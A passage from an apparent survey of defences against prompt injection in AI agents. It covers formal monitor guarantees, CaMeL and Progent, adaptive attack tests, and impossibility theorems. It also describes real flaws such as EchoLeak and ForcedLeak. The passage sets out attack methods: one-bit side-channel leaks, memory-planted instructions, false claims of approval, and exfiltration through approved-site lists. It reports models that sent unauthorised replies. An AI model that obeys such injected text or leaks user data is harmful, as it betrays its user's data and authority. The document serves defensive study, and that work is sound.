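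When an agent that can send messages has to read both an untrusted email and a secret, it matters when the agent gives up the send tool. If it reads the email, then the secret, and only then gives up the tool, an injected call can send the secret before the tool is gone. If it gives up the tool after the email but before the secret, the secret is safe, but an injected call can still send anything the agent remembers from earlier. Only a fence that removes the tool before the agent reads the email, or at the moment it does, prevents both leaks. Dongol adapted relative security from work on processors, where a barrier just before the leaking instruction is enough. That isn't enough for an agent, because an injection adds its own leaking call, which the model can make at any time after reading the injection.

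Dongol's main theorem concerns a monitor that withdraws every tool an injection can call when the agent first reads untrusted content, and never returns those tools. Under such a monitor, every plan is relatively secure if these conditions hold:

- Each injection causes a single tool call. An injected program that can change the plan's variables could replace the text of a planned message with a secret, and the plan itself would then send it.
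- The times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. They can't depend on a secret or on whether the monitor blocked an earlier call.
- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The theorem also compares only runs in which he receives the same number of messages between reads, so it can miss a leak through that number.
- The run ends. If it doesn't, the model must not be able to go on obeying injections forever.

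The proof matches each run of the agent with a run of the reference agent. Whenever the model makes an injected call, the monitor blocks it with no visible effect, and the reference agent waits. At every other step, both agents do the same thing under a monitor in the same state. The attacker therefore observes the same messages from both, so the agent also meets the uniform version of the definition.

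An assistant that handles one email after another needs its tools back for the next one. If the monitor returns the send tool while the old email is still in the model's input, an injection in that email can make the assistant use it. The monitor can safely return the tool only after a fresh session has cleared the model's input. A fence can't help when the assistant has to reply after reading an email, because it would block the reply too.

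### Approving the exact message

User approval allows an agent to send something after it has read untrusted content. If approving a reply permits the next message whatever it contains, an injected call can use the approval first to send private data. The monitor then blocks the reply the user approved.

If the user approves the exact text, an injected message gets through only when it matches that text. Dongol proves that this is secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages, provided that injections only try to send messages and the model eventually stops obeying them. But the approval leaks information through timing. Suppose an injection tries to send the user's private data before the planned reply. If the data differ from the approved text, the monitor blocks the attempt and the reply goes out at its planned step. If they are identical, the injected copy goes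 out one step early. An attacker who can measure the timing therefore learns whether the private data match the reply. This reveals very little, but it shows that a proof is valid only for an attacker who sees no more than the proof assumes.

### The agents the theorem leaves out

The results don't apply to agents whose model chooses every call, because these agents have no plan fixed in advance and so no reference agent to compare them with. The ordinary email assistant is one such agent, since its model decides what to do next after reading each result. A developer would have to rebuild the assistant around a fixed plan to use the theorem.

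Dongol also leaves out attacks that make the agent act without leaking anything. For example, the definition does not cover an injection that deletes the user's files if the attacker observes nothing as a result. It also does not cover systems of several agents, mistakes in the plan, or tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

Isabelle, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows, checked Dongol's results. The formal development is about 31,600 lines long, and AI models helped write the proofs. The check makes errors in the reasoning unlikely, but it can't show that the definitions describe a real product.

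### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for a guarantee to hold. Dongol lists seven assumptions about the software around the model. The table gives one way each could fail.

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| A trusted interpreter runs the plan | The model can skip or alter a step |
| The model reaches tools and outside content only through the monitor | The agent also has an unmonitored browser |
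| Content enters the model's input only after the monitor allows the read | The harness adds the email first and tells the monitor afterwards |
| The attacker can't see any effect of a blocked call | An error message or a public log reveals it |
| The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Showing a reply to the user loads an image from the attacker's server |
| A fresh session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content | Long-term memory brings an old instruction back |
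| The attacker can't write to trusted sources | The calendar accepts invitations from strangers |

This failure through memory has happened in practice. In an attack published in 2024, a page or document caused ChatGPT to store an instruction in its long-term memory, and the instruction made it leak the user's messages in later conversations. In Dongol's model of the attack, the fence works again if the monitor treats the memory as untrusted content.

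CaMeL and FIDES also need correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed specifies well enough how to assign them. A label that records where text came from will be wrong if the user pastes in a stranger's message. The deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so if a developer forgets a label, the monitor can't detect the gap. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but would block more legitimate actions.

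Policies can be wrong too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls writing Progent's rules by hand error-prone, and objects that when a model updates them, security depends on that model ignoring hostile text. The solver resolves this problem only if someone competent reviews the expansions. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, prove a guarantee similar to Progent's for a product that attaches signed policies to prompts. Each new prompt gets only the permissions that both its parent's policy and the newly requested policy allow, so permissions can never grow. The theorem follows directly from the definition of an intersection, and it still holds if the first policy lets the assistant email anyone, including an attacker.

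Even a small monitor can have bugs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes tests of a gate, made up of 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules, between an agent and the operating system. Testing found four defects that a design review had missed. In one version, the gate approved a description of an action without checking the file to be run, so the agent could swap the file after approval. In another, the gate blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval until Jing made each approval valid for only one use.

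The finished system reduced the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7% and wrongly denied 11.1% of legitimate tasks. The gate applies its rules the same way every time, but without the operating system's sandbox, which limits what a running program can reach, those rules let through 30.8% of the attacks. The figures with the sandbox come partly from a simulation of it. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks on the real sandbox, the overall rate was almost the same, but many individual results differed.

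### Side channels

Labels track data, but an attacker can also learn from what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system. In one, an action depends indirectly on a secret, and in the other, the attacker provokes errors. If an error stops the program only when a secret has a certain value, anyone who can tell whether the next step happened learns something about the secret.

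Dongol gives a minimal example of the first kind. A plan asks the quarantined model a question about an email and the user's notes, then sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so the monitor allows either message. An injection can make the answer depend on the notes, and the stranger then learns one bit about them. If he can trigger the plan repeatedly with different questions, he may learn the notes one bit at a time.

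FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, which allows this leak because the message contains no private data. CaMeL's strict mode also tags values according to the decisions that led to them. This should close the channel, but Dongol hasn't yet analysed that mode. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the interpreter's language inherits features from Python, including its error handling, that prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It recommends replacing the language with a simpler one designed for security.

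### Harm done through text

A monitor of tool calls can miss false text inside permitted calls, as well as the false summaries that CaMeL's developers exclude from their goals. In the Slack example, Progent's rule fixes the recipient but allows any text, so an injection could put a false deadline or a wrong account number in the summary.

False text can also undermine the guarantees about actions. When a rule doesn't settle whether a call is safe, CaMeL may ask the user to approve it. Narisetty and colleagues warn that an attacker can target the user's judgement and that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue. If a hostile email makes the assistant tell the user that a supplier has changed banks, the user may approve a payment to the attacker. The monitor would still have worked correctly, because the proof treats the user's approval as trustworthy.

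### An adaptive test of Progent

Researchers must rely partly on experiments to tell whether a deterministic monitor withstands an attacker who knows about it, especially when a model writes the rules. Shi and colleagues attacked the model that updates Progent's rules, using a simulated user who approved every change. According to Narisetty and colleagues, attacks succeeded in only about 0.5% to 4.2% of cases on GPT-4o.

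Narisetty and colleagues tried the same idea with Qwen2.5-7B, which both ran the agent and wrote Progent's rules. They used an adaptive attack to try to get the rule-writing model to permit the harmful call. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three runs on the same cases.

| AgentDojo environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
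| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think the changes meant for the rule-writing model also made the injection less persuasive to the agent. If so, the 2.6% partly reflects a weak attack. There were also few successes. Over the three runs, the standard attack succeeded about 13 times on Slack and 4 times on banking, and the adaptive attack 5 and 8 times. Without the office tasks, which provide no evidence about Progent, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

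Apart from the small model and the few tasks, the test's main limit is that it used a single attack template. The testers did not optimise the attack by computer, whereas Nasr and colleagues did so against model-level defences. The results have not been peer-reviewed, and the testers' employer builds security tools on the same principle. The experiment shows that one handwritten attack failed to get past Progent, which is much weaker evidence than a failed search with hundreds of attempts per case.

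They also didn't try an attack that uses only calls the rules already permit. Such an attack doesn't have to fool the rule-writing model, and Progent can't stop it because its rules don't record where an argument came from. For example, if the user's task requires a payment and the rule allows any recipient, an injection only has to change the account number. Narisetty and colleagues name this as the next experiment.

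### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

*AgentDyn* provides an independent test of how much this kind of enforcement reduces an agent's usefulness. Its 60 user tasks involve GitHub, shopping and daily life, and pairing them with the attacker's goals gives 560 attacked cases. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses these tasks, CaMeL completed none of them with any of the models tested, with or without an attack. No attack succeeded either, but this isn't evidence of security, because the agent completed no tasks at all.

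Part of the failure may come from the set-up. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own experiments on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each environment. The tasks are also a poor match for a system that plans first. *AutoDojo* classes only 18 of them as fully specified by the user's request, while 30 leave open an argument, such as a name or an amount, and 12 leave open what the agent should do.

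Peters-Gill and colleagues expect CaMeL's drawbacks to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That should help with the fully specified tasks and some of those with a missing argument. It is unlikely to help much with the other 12, because even a perfect planner can't specify in advance an action it will learn about only from an email.

Progent can handle such tasks in principle, because its rules can change as the agent works. But Narisetty and colleagues say that *AgentDyn* also found it hard to assign suitable policies on realistic tasks, and that the defences blocked legitimate actions. When an email is the only source for an action, a monitor has to refuse the action, ask the user, or trust the email.

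## Whether an attack class can be ruled out inside the model

When an assistant has to act on what an email says, its user depends on the model's judgement. Nobody has proved that emails cannot mislead a language model of useful size, and three recent papers argue that certain kinds of complete protection are impossible.

### Too many inputs to try

Ruling out an attack class requires a proof because a tester can't run the agent on every possible email. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, different texts of 20 tokens. A tester running a billion tests per second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^26 of them. Most of these texts are gibberish, but a tester can't skip them, because computer-optimised attacks often look like gibberish. Even with only ten plausible choices for each token, there would be 10^200 texts of 200 tokens, the length of a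 short email.

Exhaustive testing becomes feasible when outsiders can't write free text. If a form only lets an outsider choose one of 16 time slots on one of 30 days, there are 480 possible inputs. A tester can run all of them for a given request and calendar, provided the model is deterministic. For free text, a proof has to cover enormous sets of inputs at once, and it needs a precise definition of failure.

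### No rule for what counts as an instruction

Defining a model's failure as obeying an instruction in outside text misses some attacks and counts some wanted behaviour as failure. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The mention of approval is a statement, not an instruction, but whether the assistant should pay depends on whether it is true. Conversely, "please confirm by Friday" is an instruction, and a user who has asked the assistant to handle routine mail wants it followed.

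One test used 4,200 pairs of generated business emails that differed in one clause. The clause was either a claim that the assistant already had permission to reply or neutral text. Meta's PromptGuard and its successor had AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing gives 0.5. The filters were unlikely to do well because they received only the email, and whether the assistant may reply depends on what the user asked for.

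Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B and to Meta SecAlign, a version of that model trained to resist injections. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

| User's request | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summarise only | Claims permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply where needed | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
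| Reply where needed | Claims permission | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The correct figures would be 0% in the first two rows and about 100% in the others. The false claim made little difference to either model, but the security training greatly increased the number of unauthorised replies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest, as one explanation, that the training taught the model to resist only the usual form of an injection. If so, a model proven to always resist that form could still have sent these replies.

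### Formal verification of neural networks

A verification tool treats a neural network as a mathematical function. The user specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the output. The tool proves that the condition holds for every input in the range, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

One method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values each part of the network can take, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "hostile" is above the highest possible score for "harmless", no input in the range can change the verdict. The calculated ranges are usually too wide, because the method ignores how quantities depend on one another. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but treating the two x's as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up over many layers. Tools reduce them by splitting the input range into smaller pieces, which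 takes more time.

The networks in the field's annual competition show the scale at which researchers work. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the largest entry was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and that the only language task used a sentence classifier with about 4,000. The competition also included two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. These had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters; Llama 3.3 70B has about a million times as many. They classified about 60% of small images correctly, and the verification tools had to determine whether changing each colour value by at most 1/255 could change the classification.

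*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certificates to transformers on the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but only for a bounded neighbourhood around a given input. *BlockCert* (2025) studies a model with 1.1 billion parameters, but its overall bound combines errors measured on test prompts with an unproved assumption about how much each part of the model can amplify a change. The paper states that it gives no formal guarantee for all inputs of a real language model.

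Even with faster tools, a small numerical range around one email may contain no other email, because replacing even one word changes the model's input by a large amount. The proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, while real hardware rounds. Ladner and colleagues had to tighten the competition's rules this year because rounding could make one tool's proof and another's counterexample both seem correct.

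### A certificate for text

Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated distance of an input alters the output. Unlike a test, it covers every attack within that distance. A common way to obtain such a proof is randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many copies of the input with random noise added and takes the most common answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from the ICML conference, give the distance within which the answer cannot change:

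r = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the share of copies that produce the most common answer, and p₂ is an upper bound on the share for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Because the shares come from a sample, the certificate holds only at a stated confidence level.

Noise of this kind suits images. For text, a filter can delete words at random instead. Suppose a filter takes many random samples of five words from a 100-word email, classifies each sample as hostile or harmless, and follows the majority. An attacker who replaces d words affects only the samples that contain at least one of them. The share of samples he leaves untouched is:

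C(100 − d, 5) / C(100, 5)

If he replaces four words, this share is 81.2%, so he can change at most 18.8% of the votes. If 70% of the samples from the original email counted as hostile, at least 51.2% still will, and the filter still blocks the email. If he can choose from 100,000 words, this calculation covers more than 10^26 altered emails. If he replaces five words, he might change 23% of the votes, and the proof fails. Even when every sample counts as hostile, the certificate covers at most 12 replaced words. Smaller samples would raise that limit, but a five-word sample already gives the filter very little to judge.

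This certificate covers only attacks that change a few words of an existing text, which doesn't match what an injection does. A stranger who emails the assistant writes all 100 words himself, and an attacker who plants text in somebody else's document usually adds whole sentences. The certificate would only stop an attacker from getting a known hostile email past the filter by swapping a few words.

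Cullen and colleagues also stress that the certificate doesn't show that the filter's verdict was right. It measures only the distance to the nearest input that would get a different verdict. If the filter mistakes a hostile email for a harmless one, it can certify the mistake, and a filter that calls everything harmless can certify every email at any distance. The researchers add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns which inputs won't change the verdict and can skip them when searching for an attack.

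*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends this research by arguing that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for critical uses, and that proofs end the cycle of defences and new attacks. The argument is good for an image classifier whose attacker makes tiny changes, but an assistant can meet this minimum and still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

### Certificates that count sources

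A certificate can cover a limited number of hostile documents instead of a limited number of changed words. RobustRAG, a 2024 method for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. According to *RAGSentinel* (2026), this gives a proof that holds against any attacker who plants up to a set number of documents, even one who knows the defence. *PRA-RAG* (2026) is a more recent example of such work.

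*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to actions such as paying an invoice. The user's request fixes the type of action, the transaction and the eligible sources before the agent reads anything untrusted. The model then reads each source separately and extracts a value, such as the amount owed. If an attacker controls at most k of N independent sources, the certifier accepts a value when at most k sources disagree with it and no other value passes the same test.

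With five sources and k = 2, at least three honest sources give the true amount. At most two sources disagree with it, so it passes. Any false amount has at least three sources against it and fails. With four sources, two honest and two hostile ones could produce a tie. The certifier can't tell which pair is lying, so it has to refer the payment to a person. To be sure of accepting the true value despite an attack, it therefore needs:

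N > 2k

A stricter rule accepts a value only if all sources agree. It never accepts a false value as long as at least one source is honest, but a single hostile source can block every payment.

Sources count as independent only if the attacker has to corrupt them separately. In one example from the paper, a software package has a build record and a link back from its code repository. Both depend on GitHub, so they count as one source. Real evidence seldom meets the requirement. Of 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions, only about 15% appeared on lists from three or more issuing authorities, and about three-quarters appeared on lists from only one. None of 450 software packages had three independent sources. When a value has only one source, as a supplier's bank account often does, the certifier checks it against a trusted list.

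Pandey and colleagues tested the certifier with five current models. An injection fooled four of them, and an agent without the certifier then made the fraudulent payment in most attacks. The certifier accepted no unsafe action, though the attacks in this experiment were not optimised against it.

The proof holds even if a hostile source misleads the model completely, because that source still gets only one vote. But it assumes that the model reads the honest sources correctly. One model does all the reading, so a single fault could affect every reading at once, which would break the guarantee. The certifier is therefore a form of enforcement outside the model that uses redundant evidence. It can't help with a stranger's meeting request, because the stranger's email is the only source.

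### A false claim that looks like a true one

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's impossibility argument starts from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. Each norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which the information may pass, called the transmission principle. For example, a laboratory may send a patient's results to the patient's doctor in confidence, but not to the patient's employer.

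Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend this to actions. The transmission principle becomes the authority for the action, such as the user's permission. An attacker can make a forbidden action look legitimate by supplying a false value for any of the five parts, or by falsely claiming that the action serves the user's interests.

Their theorem needs two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the head of department really has approved the refund. In the other, an attacker has written the same email and nobody has approved anything. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability p in both. It therefore makes the wrong payment with probability p in the second situation and refuses the right one with probability 1 − p in the first:

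p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of these error rates must be 50% or more, however intelligent the model is.

The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on whether such pairs of situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that the theorem doesn't show that they exist in every deployment. If the assistant can look up the approval in the finance department's records, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem doesn't apply. They reply that attackers can invent unlimited contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. They expect more unverifiable cases as agents become more autonomous. This prediction seems likely to hold for assistants that deal with strangers, but it isn't part of the proof.

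They also tested 150 scenarios in which the user had not authorised any replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails that gave an assistant false context, and revised them for up to 15 rounds in each of three runs. The assistant, which used the same model, sent an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. The first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked without changes on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. The assistant had standing instructions to send emails without asking whenever appropriate, so a more restricted assistant might send fewer unauthorised replies.

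The theorem concerns what the decision-maker can observe, so it applies to ordinary software as well as to neural networks. A monitor that takes permissions only from the user's request would have blocked every reply in the experiment, since p would be zero. It would also block a reply that the user had approved elsewhere. Enforcement outside the model can therefore guarantee that an unverified claim never triggers an action, but only by refusing even when the claim is true.

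### Wrappers that change inputs smoothly

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, which are programs that rewrite each input before the model receives it. They give every input a harm score and call it safe if the score is below a threshold. Their main theorem has these premises:

- The possible inputs form a connected space, meaning one without gaps, and include both safe and unsafe inputs.
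- The harm score changes continuously, so nearly identical inputs have nearly identical scores.
- The wrapper is continuous too, so nearly identical inputs get nearly identical rewrites.
- The wrapper preserves utility by leaving every safe input unchanged.

A continuous wrapper that leaves every safe input unchanged can't make all unsafe inputs safe if the input space is connected. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own harm score, and inputs below 0.5 are safe. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 is unsafe. The general proof works the same way. The wrapper must leave inputs at the edge of the safe region unchanged, and because the space is connected, at least one of those inputs is unsafe.

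So far, the theorem guarantees only one failure exactly at the threshold, which may be harmless. Bhatt and colleagues prove that a whole region stays unsafe if the harm score rises steeply enough next to that point:

G > ℓ × (K + 1)

Here G is the slope of the score, K limits how much the wrapper can stretch the distance between two inputs, and ℓ limits how much the score can change per unit of distance that the wrapper moves an input.

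The easiest premise to dispute is that the wrapper is continuous. If the safe inputs are the numbers below 0.5, a wrapper that turns every number from 0.5 upwards into 0 makes every input safe and leaves the safe ones unchanged. It can do this because it is discontinuous at 0.5. Ordinary filters that either pass an email or withhold it are discontinuous too. Text also has gaps, since nothing lies halfway between two words. Bhatt and colleagues respond that scores for a finite set of texts can always be extended to a continuous function on a connected space. But the added points between texts are not emails that anyone could send, so a failure there harms nobody.

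The paper also proves a version of the result for finite sets, without assuming continuity. A wrapper that leaves safe inputs alone and makes all the others safe must turn at least two different inputs into the same one. A filter that replaces each hostile email with a blank message does this without removing anything the user wanted.

Their own data show that the theorem depends on the wrapper being continuous. They mapped the behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid of prompt styles, where 66 of the 82 filled cells were unsafe. Simulated wrappers that moved inputs in jumps left fewer unsafe cells as the permitted jump grew, and eventually left none. These wrappers were not usable defences, because they relied on knowing every cell's score in advance.

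Bhatt and colleagues state that the trilemma does not cover training, changes to the model's design, discontinuous filters, checks on the model's output or human review. It therefore does not apply to a monitor that allows or denies tool calls, because such a monitor checks the model's output and makes discontinuous decisions.

### Filters that are cheaper than the model

Companies usually want a filter to use much less computation than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to argue that some attacks will always get past such a filter. Its main result relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist but have not proved it.

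The proof starts with any source of sufficiently varied harmless prompts. Ball and colleagues construct an attacker who hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle, and hides the puzzle in the random choices used to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. They also construct a language model that has enough time to solve the puzzle and then follows the instruction. The filter has too little time to solve it. Because telling the attacker's prompts from harmless ones would require breaking the puzzle, the filter must treat both kinds almost alike.

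The theorem proves that such a model exists but does not show that any model in use behaves this way, which is the most obvious reason to doubt its practical importance. Ball and colleagues concede that the model may be contrived, but they point to a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed contrived until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

The assumption that the filter has less computing power than the model is also open to question, since a company could run a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues answer that the company would then have to secure the filter as well, and could use it in place of the model. They also prove theorems that cover even powerful filters, but these assume that the model shares a secret with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use. Such a model cooperates with the attacker, whereas in an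 ordinary injection a stranger misleads a model that its developer meant to be trustworthy.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model, but they also say that filtering outputs is trivial when it is easy to decide whether an output is harmful. It is easy to check a recipient against an address book, but much harder to judge whether a business plan quietly recommends excluding certain kinds of clients, which is one of their examples. Their results therefore don't rule out monitors that enforce simple rules on tool calls, but they count against relying on a filter that uses little compute to recognise every harmful text.

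### Impossible, rare and expensive

None of the three papers proves that successful attacks must be common or easy to find. An attacker could in theory break ordinary encryption by guessing the key, but this would take far too much computation. Similarly, a successful injection could exist among the 10^100 possible texts of 20 tokens and still take too much computation to find.

People who expect training to keep lowering attack success rates can therefore accept all three theorems. Bhatt and colleagues' theorem excludes training, and Ball and colleagues' conclusion favours it because they want the judgement to be made inside the model. The falling rates in system cards support the expectation that training will keep helping, as does *SecPO* (2026). *SecPO* describes a method that estimates how an ideal model would respond to a text containing an injection, then trains the real model to respond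 in the same way. The most successful of three adaptive attacks had a 13.3% success rate against the resulting model, compared with 94.0% against Meta SecAlign.

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that attacks now need an impractical amount of computation, as breaking encryption does. Cryptographers can estimate the computation that the best known attack on a cipher needs, and decades of attempts to find a better one support the estimate. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a trained model. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2% before adaptive attackers tested it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, concludes that existing studies show a partial reduction in risk, not a general solution.

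Clearer permissions can also lower the rates. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave models 100 email threads, each containing an authorised request and an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message in 65% of the threads and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user had said that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rates fell to 12% and zero. No attacker was trying to defeat the rule, so the zero is only weak evidence that the rule would stop a determined attacker.

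Better training can help only up to a point with claims the agent can't check, because even a perfect model would lack the information it needs. If ten of 1,000 refund requests mention an invented approval, and nothing in the emails distinguishes them from the rest, the assistant can be sure of avoiding the ten losses only by also refusing or querying the 990 honest requests.

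## Evidence from deployed agents

No laboratory test can tell a company how many of its refund requests will mention an invented approval. The company has to look at its own mail. Observing agents in use also covers parts of a product that benchmarks leave out, such as the browser that displays the assistant's answers. But observation rarely yields a success rate, because the number of incidents the public hears about depends on four quantities:

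reported incidents = attacks × success rate × share noticed × share disclosed

Two vendors can each disclose one incident in a year even if an attack on one vendor's product is 1,000 times as likely to succeed as an attack on the other's. Suppose the first vendor's product faces 100,000 attacks, of which 0.01% succeed. The vendor notices five of the ten successes and discloses one. The second vendor's product faces 1,000 attacks, of which 10% succeed. That vendor notices ten of the 100 successes and discloses one.

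Successful attacks are easy to miss because many agents act under their user's login. Their logs attribute every action to the user, even when an injection caused it (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*). Disclosure can also come late. The researchers who found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's workplace assistant, reported it to the company in January 2025, but the public didn't learn of it until June (Willison, 2025). A buyer who searched for known flaws in between would not have found it. Because the most studied products collect the most published flaws, Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked closely.

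### Planted instructions on the public web

Some injection attempts are visible on public web pages. For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google's security teams looked for them in Common Crawl, which publishes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages. They first used software to pick out pages with phrases typical of known injections. They then used Gemini to assess what each suspicious text was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results. Searching for phrases alone would not have worked, because most of the pages it found were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

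Most of the real injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep agents away. A smaller group was meant to steal data or delete the user's files. Google judged these unsophisticated and attributed most of them to individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. It found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

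The number of pages in the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives only the percentage, so readers can't tell whether the group grew from 25 pages to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 25,000 to 33,000, which could not. The scan also misses unfamiliar wording, most social media, and everything behind a login, including the emails that an assistant reads.

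Even an exact count of planted instructions would not be evidence for or against any defence, because Google counted pages and did not measure how many agents read them or what those agents did next. Attempts could rise because attacks have started to work or because more people are curious, even while defences improve. The scan is more useful for writing a threat model. If most attackers on the web still copy simple, known texts, a benchmark of fixed attacks imitates them fairly well for now, but Google expects attacks to grow in both scale and sophistication.

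The security company Forcepoint ran a similar scan, and neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it takes as a sign of organised tooling.

Attackers also plant instructions in software that agents install. Ox Security, another vendor, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that, among the components Ox flagged as suspicious, injected instructions appeared in 22% of MCP servers, which supply agents with tools, and 26% of "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular tasks. These percentages don't show how common such instructions are across all components.

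### Flaws in commercial assistants

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a user's work email and files. An attacker could steal data by sending the user an email, and the user didn't have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes several defences that should have prevented the theft. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, a filter removed suspicious links from Copilot's answers, and a content security policy limited the sites from which the user's browser could load images. Researchers at Aim Labs got past all of them. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and had fixed it by the time it published its advisory, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

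A year later, the security company Varonis found another way to steal data through Copilot, by trying an idea that had worked on the consumer version against the enterprise version. The attack in Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) requires the user to click one link to a genuine Microsoft address. Microsoft's safeguard for making Copilot's output harmless took effect only once the answer was complete, but the browser began displaying the answer before then. The list of approved sites also failed, because it included a Microsoft service through which data could still reach an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw critical and has fixed it too. Varonis advises other developers to clean output at the moment of display and to review their lists of approved sites.

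In a third case, an outsider could extract customer data from Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, by filling in a public contact form. The list of approved sites included a domain whose registration had expired, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce received a report of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and introduced new protection on 8 September, and the flaw became public on 25 September. The company recovered the domain and now lets its agents send output only to addresses on a trusted list (The Hacker News, 2025).

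All three attacks got past a list of approved sites, a form of enforcement outside the model. In each case the list included a site the attacker could use, so a proof that data could go only to listed sites would not have protected anyone.

Researchers found all three of these flaws, and none of them shows how often anyone lost data. Neelou and colleagues say that confirmed real-world compromises are concentrated in connectors, packages and the platforms beneath agents, while complete injection attacks come mostly from demonstrations. This may be because attackers still prefer the older methods, or because injections are harder to notice afterwards.

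### A review of 100 production agents

The AI Risk Quadrant (Neelou et al., June 2026) scored 100 agents on the market and found that 98 combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to act on the outside world. Adversa AI, which sells agent security, leads the project.

This review scored the agents from public documents, without attacking them. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, a series of AI programs collected the documents, built a profile of each agent and assigned the scores. Other AI reviewers checked the scores against the evidence, and people examined the flagged results and approved the final set. The scores describe each product's default settings, so protections that customers have to switch on do not raise the score.

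Each agent gets three scores. Attack surface (A) measures how easily someone could compromise the agent, from 1 to 10. Blast radius (B) measures how much damage would follow, also from 1 to 10. Defence controls (D) is the sum of up to three points for each of five kinds of protection: input filters, isolation, limits on actions, output filters and monitoring. A control can earn three points only with public evidence such as published tests or open code, at most two with detailed vendor documents, and at most one if the reviewers have to infer it from the product's design.

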